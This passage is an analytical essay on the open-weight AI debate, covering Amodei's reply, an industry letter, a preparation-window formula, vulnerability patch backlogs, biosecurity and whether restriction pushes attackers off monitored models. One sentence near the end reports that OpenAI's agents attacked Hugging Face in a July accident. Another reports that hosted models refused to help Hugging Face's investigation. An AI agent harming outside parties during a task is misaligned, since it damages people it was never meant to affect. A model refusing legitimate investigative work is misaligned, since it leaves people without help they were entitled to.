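Amodei's reply, published on Anthropic's site, relies more on the fact that release is irreversible. This is one reason he thinks open-weight models are potentially riskier than closed ones. However, he opposes banning American companies from using Chinese models, since attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

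He proposes tighter controls on chips, a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He doesn't specify in the reply what should happen to a model that fails, but he had already supported letting the government block unacceptably risky releases, so a failing open model would presumably stay private. He says research on modular training by Anthropic and the company AE Studio might make open-weight models safer. He accepts that the tests would have to cover Chinese developers, and thinks China might cooperate on preventing biological weapons because that is in its own interest.

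Amodei worries most that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States has and use them for permanent military superiority or repression. This worry has little to do with open weights, because such a government could train its most dangerous model in secret and never publish it. His main answer is chip controls.

### The case for strengthening the ecosystem

People on the other side argue from different premises:

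1. Dangerous capabilities spread whatever one developer or government does.
2. Restrictions take good models away from defenders and concentrate power in the few companies that hold them.
3. Patching, detection and wide access reduce harm no matter who has the capability.

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) argues that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. It also argues that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. It acknowledges that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", including modified versions that are hard to trace. Its signatories call for more computing power for start-ups and researchers and public investment in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and they oppose premature restrictions on open models.

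Reports of how many companies signed differ because the list kept growing. NDTV's *The Great AI Rift* gives 25 on the day of publication, PPC Land gives 77 by the time of Amodei's reply, and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, gives 235 by 2 August. A later August version lists 273, including Google and OpenAI, which NDTV describes as non-signatories. Many of the signatories have a commercial interest in open models, while Anthropic has the opposite interest. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and Meta earns its money from advertising, so giving away weights costs it little and undercuts rivals that charge for access.

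*Model Panic*, from the Washington think tank R Street Institute, asks whether restricting one provider controls a capability or only decides who can use it easily. It argues that Mythos Preview's abilities had spread beyond Glasswing within weeks, and says that AISLE and Vidoc Security matched Anthropic's results with older open-weight models. This evidence is weaker than *Model Panic* suggests, because Vidoc used the closed models Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and AISLE's evidence is much more about finding flaws than exploiting them. GLM-5.3 later provided better support for the argument.

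R Street also argues that the June suspension sent customers to Chinese developers. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* makes a similar case, reporting that Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads on Hugging Face over the past year. It concludes that export controls can gain time but can't determine who leads in AI. This argument is mainly about national influence, since a larger market share for American models would not by itself stop anyone from misusing a Chinese one.

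In *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, Joshua Saxe, who has had a long career in cybersecurity, argues that defenders were losing long before AI. When his employers hired people to test their defences, the testers succeeded alarmingly often. If attackers could already break in when they chose, newly discovered flaws would help them little, and Saxe points out that AI had not produced a surge in breaches.

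He hopes that companies will eventually have a hundred AI agents for every human security engineer, finding flaws and helping to repair them. Building them would take an enormous amount of work, so he wants junior engineers, students and hobbyists to have the best models too. He says people had the same fears about strong encryption in the 1990s and about Metasploit, a toolkit for testing and attacking computers, and he thinks openness was the right choice both times. He says he would support locking down a model if the evidence ever supported doing so.

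### Where the letter and the reply disagree

Amodei agrees with much of the industry letter, including its claims that open weights widen access and give customers more control. He and the signatories both want targeted measures against illicit distillation. But he doubts that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely.

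The signatories and Amodei also disagree about when to act. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants tests before release. With open weights, harm might appear only after thousands of people have copies of the model.

But Amodei expects too much of testing when he suggests it can settle whether attackers or defenders benefit more. A tester can measure how many exploits a model writes, but who benefits depends on how quickly thousands of organisations repair their systems, which no test of the model can measure.

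### The preparation window

AISI takes a third position, compatible with parts of both arguments, and treats the capability lag as time for defenders to prepare. Even some opponents of restrictions accept that they gain time. Krikorian is chief technology officer at Mozilla, which signed the industry letter. His *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* calls the June suspension reckless but says an export control can provide "friction and time".

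Defenders can't use the whole lag. They lose part of it waiting for access and another part repairing what they find. What remains is the preparation window:

preparation window = capability lag − time to get access − time to fix a flaw

Suppose an open-weight model matches a closed one after five months. A company that makes hospital software waits two months for access to the closed model and needs two months to fix each flaw. That leaves 5 − 2 − 2 = 1 month, the third, in which the company can find flaws and still fix them before the open model appears. If it finds a flaw in the fourth or fifth month, attackers will be able to use the open model to look for that flaw before the company has fixed it.

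If GLM-5.3 roughly matches Mythos Preview, as Fasano and colleagues suggest, the lag for Mythos Preview was also about five months. The table uses that lag and assumed repair times for defenders who got access to Anthropic's Mythos models at different times.

| Defender | Months to get access | Months to fix a flaw | Preparation window in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Glasswing partner | 0 | 2 | 3 |
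| Partner admitted in early June | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Partner admitted in early June, slower repairs | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Defender admitted in October | 6 | 2 | −3 |

The case in the last row became possible on 6 October, when Anthropic merged Glasswing with a programme for vetted security teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. The first of the new programme's three tiers covers work such as incident response and malware analysis, and is open to security teams, operators of critical infrastructure, open-source maintainers and researchers with a record of reporting flaws. It gives a much wider group access to Mythos 5.1. But anyone who waited for this access would have got a Mythos model about a month after they could have downloaded GLM-5.3, which was also available to attackers.

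The result depends heavily on the lag. If access and repairs take two months each, AISI's range of four to seven months leaves a window of zero to three months. The formula also counts a flaw as fixed once a patch exists, although users may take weeks or years to install it. Publishing a patch can also help attackers for a while, since GLM-5.3 has turned Firefox's published fixes into working exploits.

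### How many flaws have been patched

Anthropic publishes a count of the flaws that all its Claude models, not only Mythos Preview, have found in open-source software. According to the first version, recorded in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 vulnerabilities in 281 projects by 22 May and knew of patches for 97, or about 6 percent. By 2 November, it had disclosed 5,087 in 680 projects and knew of patches for 629, or about 12 percent (Anthropic, 2026).

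Although the percentage doubled, the backlog of unpatched flaws tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Between the two dates, Anthropic disclosed about 650 flaws a month and maintainers patched about 100. At that rate, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the November backlog, even if Anthropic reported no new flaws.

Both percentages include recent reports that maintainers had hardly had time to read, so it is fairer to count only the flaws disclosed by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches were for those flaws, about 61 percent of the flaws still had no patch that Anthropic knew of more than five months later, by which time the whole lag in the worked example would have passed. Some reports may have been wrong, and maintainers may have fixed some flaws without Anthropic noticing, but two months still looks optimistic as a typical repair time for open-source software.

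Maintainers are one bottleneck, and reviewing and reporting flaws is another. Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws by November, but outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of them. The firms confirmed 94 percent of those, and 1,862 had reached maintainers by this route. Anthropic sent another 3,225 findings directly, without that outside review. It says that human review limits the pace and that many confirmed flaws are still waiting because nobody has had the capacity to report them.

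VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, gives a much lower count of 217 fixes in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports the same figure. VulnCheck counted the entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, which withholds details of many findings. The dashboard's figure of 629 is probably closer to the truth because it includes every patch that Anthropic knows about.

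VulnCheck also shows the work that the reports create for maintainers, who have to read every one. Of 34 published reports that Anthropic's automated scanner sent to the curl project, maintainers rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, rated six as low severity, and had yet to assess the other nine.

Well-staffed developers do much better at fixing bugs. Anthropic says Google has patched all 62 of the Chrome vulnerabilities it reported, according to Kumari's *Unreleased Claude model found attack chains in Chrome, Safari*. Krikorian says the Firefox team fixed, in a single release, 271 bugs that Mythos Preview had found.

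The results for Glasswing as a whole look more like the open-source figures. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports more than 9,300 patches for over 135,000 flaws, most of them found by 33 partner organisations. One patch can fix several flaws, so the share of flaws fixed may be higher than the 7 percent these numbers suggest. In June, Schneier (2026) found the low patch count suspicious and criticised Anthropic for withholding details in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*. Given the later figures, a shortage of reviewers and maintainers is a likely explanation for the low count, though outsiders still can't check most of the findings.

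### What the backlog means for each side

The backlog weakens the claim that delay saves lives, because finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it. But the backlog is also a reason not to have published Mythos Preview's weights in April, when attackers could have searched for the same flaws and maintainers had patched almost none of them. A longer delay would have helped, but Anthropic could not stop Z.AI from releasing GLM-5.3.

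The figures support Krikorian's view that the scarce resource is the capacity to sort reports and write patches. They offer less support for wide access as a way to strengthen the ecosystem, because if thousands more people used strong models to search open-source code, the same maintainers would receive even more reports. Access helps more when defenders can repair the systems they examine, or when the model also writes and tests the fix. The industry letter includes requests for computing power and shared datasets but none for money to pay maintainers.

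VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic. That fits Saxe's argument that attackers aren't short of flaws to exploit. But it could also be because defenders fixed the flaws before attackers learned of them, so it doesn't show that searching for the flaws was unnecessary.

Developers can try to lengthen the window by demanding faster repairs. Anthropic explained in May that the industry's convention has been to publish a flaw 90 days after its discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if one appears sooner. From January 2027, Anthropic will allow 30 days for serious flaws it reports and 45 for the rest, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*. Anthropic says it is making the change because other models are increasingly likely to find the same flaws.

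If maintainers met the 30-day deadline, the window in the worked example would grow from one month to two. But a deadline doesn't give volunteers more time to work on patches, and if they miss it, attackers can read about an unfixed flaw. Anthropic says it will include a patch or another protective measure with its reports where possible, which should help more than the deadline alone.

### Why biology is different

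Software is unusually easy to repair because millions of computers can install a patch within days. Amodei worries that biology will favour attackers much more strongly. He thinks sufficiently capable models may be able to turn pandemic-level viruses into weapons quickly, using widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. His example of such a defence is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and supply COVID-19 vaccines.

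A short delay would then be of little use. If a defence takes two years and the lag is five months, even defenders who get access on the first day would finish 19 months too late. They also can't develop a vaccine against a virus that nobody has identified. A restriction on dangerous biological capability would therefore have to last for years or keep the capability out of published models. AISI's estimate of the lag covers only hacking, so the lag in biology could be longer or shorter.

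Unlike a hacker, however, a biological attacker has to obtain materials, grow an organism and keep it dangerous outside the laboratory, and good written instructions help with only part of this. Amodei's claim about widely available materials is a prediction about future models, and his reply cites no experiment to support it. Testing models on written questions can't settle the matter, and it would be much more informative to compare novices working in a laboratory with and without a model's help.

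Restricting biological capability also affects ordinary users less, because biological capability is easier to separate from everyday skills than hacking is from programming. The case for restriction is therefore stronger in biology, if models can substantially help people with the laboratory work. In cybersecurity, fixing software flaws faster would protect people whichever model attackers use.

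### Does restriction push people out of sight?

Opponents of restrictions also argue that people who lose access to a monitored model will use one that nobody monitors. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) predicts that restricting open-weight models without providing supervised alternatives would lead people to unapproved tools, foreign providers and smuggled chips. It cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia processors, and a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69 percent of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools.

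This evidence is indirect because it shows that people evade restrictions, but not how many switch to unmonitored models when they lose access to a hosted one. The employees in the Gartner survey were using public services, whose hosts could still see what they did. A few cases are more direct, such as Hugging Face's switch to GLM-5.2 when hosted models refused to help with its investigation.

Growing use of open weights is also not evidence of displacement by itself, because many people switch to save money. The bank Revolut moved 2,000 engineers from Claude and OpenAI's Codex to Chinese open-weight models and cut its coding costs by 90 percent, according to Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*.

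Fear of exposure may matter more to attackers than price. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that monitoring helped limit attackers' use of the best hosted models, because they risked revealing their methods and targets. GLM-5.2 removed that risk. If he is right, there is a real danger that attackers will move to a good open model once one exists. But this also weakens his other argument, that the lack of a surge in breaches shows attackers have little to gain from AI, since they may have held back because they were being monitored. Breaches after GLM-5.2's release in June 2026 are therefore better evidence of what attackers can gain from AI than those before it.

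Whether a restriction does more good than harm depends on how many attackers give up. Suppose again that a host detects half of the attackers who use its model and investigators detect one in 50 of those who run their own. Of 100 attackers, 50 go undetected on the hosted model. If the host shuts them out and they all switch to a private model, 98 go undetected. The restriction reduces the number of undetected attackers only if at least about half of them give up. These rates are invented, and the calculation ignores that the private model may be weaker. But it shows why a restriction that is useful while open models are poor can become counterproductive as they improve and fewer attackers give up.

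Gomes proposes keeping people where somebody can supervise them, for example by subsidising access to monitored cloud services. He also suggests chips that can verify what software they are running. Subsidies might keep many honest users on monitored services, but he accepts that people who want to avoid oversight would still leave. Verification would take years to become common, because existing chips would stay in use.

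### Disagreements about facts and values

Better evidence could settle some of this dispute. Researchers could track whether wider access to strong models does more to shorten the time maintainers take to fix a flaw or the time attackers take to exploit it. They could also check whether breaches rise after each capable open-weight release. If breaches stayed level for a year after GLM-5.3, Saxe's position would look considerably stronger, while a sharp rise would support Amodei's.

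There is also a factual dispute about where the danger lies. In a reply to Amodei, the programmer antirez calls open weights the mildest of AI's risks and expects the first serious accident to happen inside a leading laboratory during testing of a new model. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in an accident of roughly this kind. But accidents at closed laboratories don't make misuse of open models less likely, and policy can address both.

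Other differences would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. Amodei wants highly capable models to be tested for safety before release, while Saxe wants evidence of harm before restrictions are imposed. When the evidence is unclear, those rules lead to opposite decisions. Choosing between them means deciding whether it is worse to publish a dangerous model or to withhold a useful one.

People also disagree about how much power to leave with a few companies and officials. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that the greater risk at present is to innovation and liberty rather than to security. Krikorian objects that the government switched off Fable 5 without a published threshold or an independent review. Someone could accept everything Amodei says about the danger of open weights and still think that spreading the capability is safer than trusting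 whoever can switch models off.

Restriction also harms people who have no say in it. Gomes cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which had processors suitable for AI. For many other countries, a downloaded model small enough for ordinary servers may be the only capable one they can run domestically. If Washington and Beijing agreed to stop their developers from publishing strong models, those countries would depend more on foreign services that either government could cut off.
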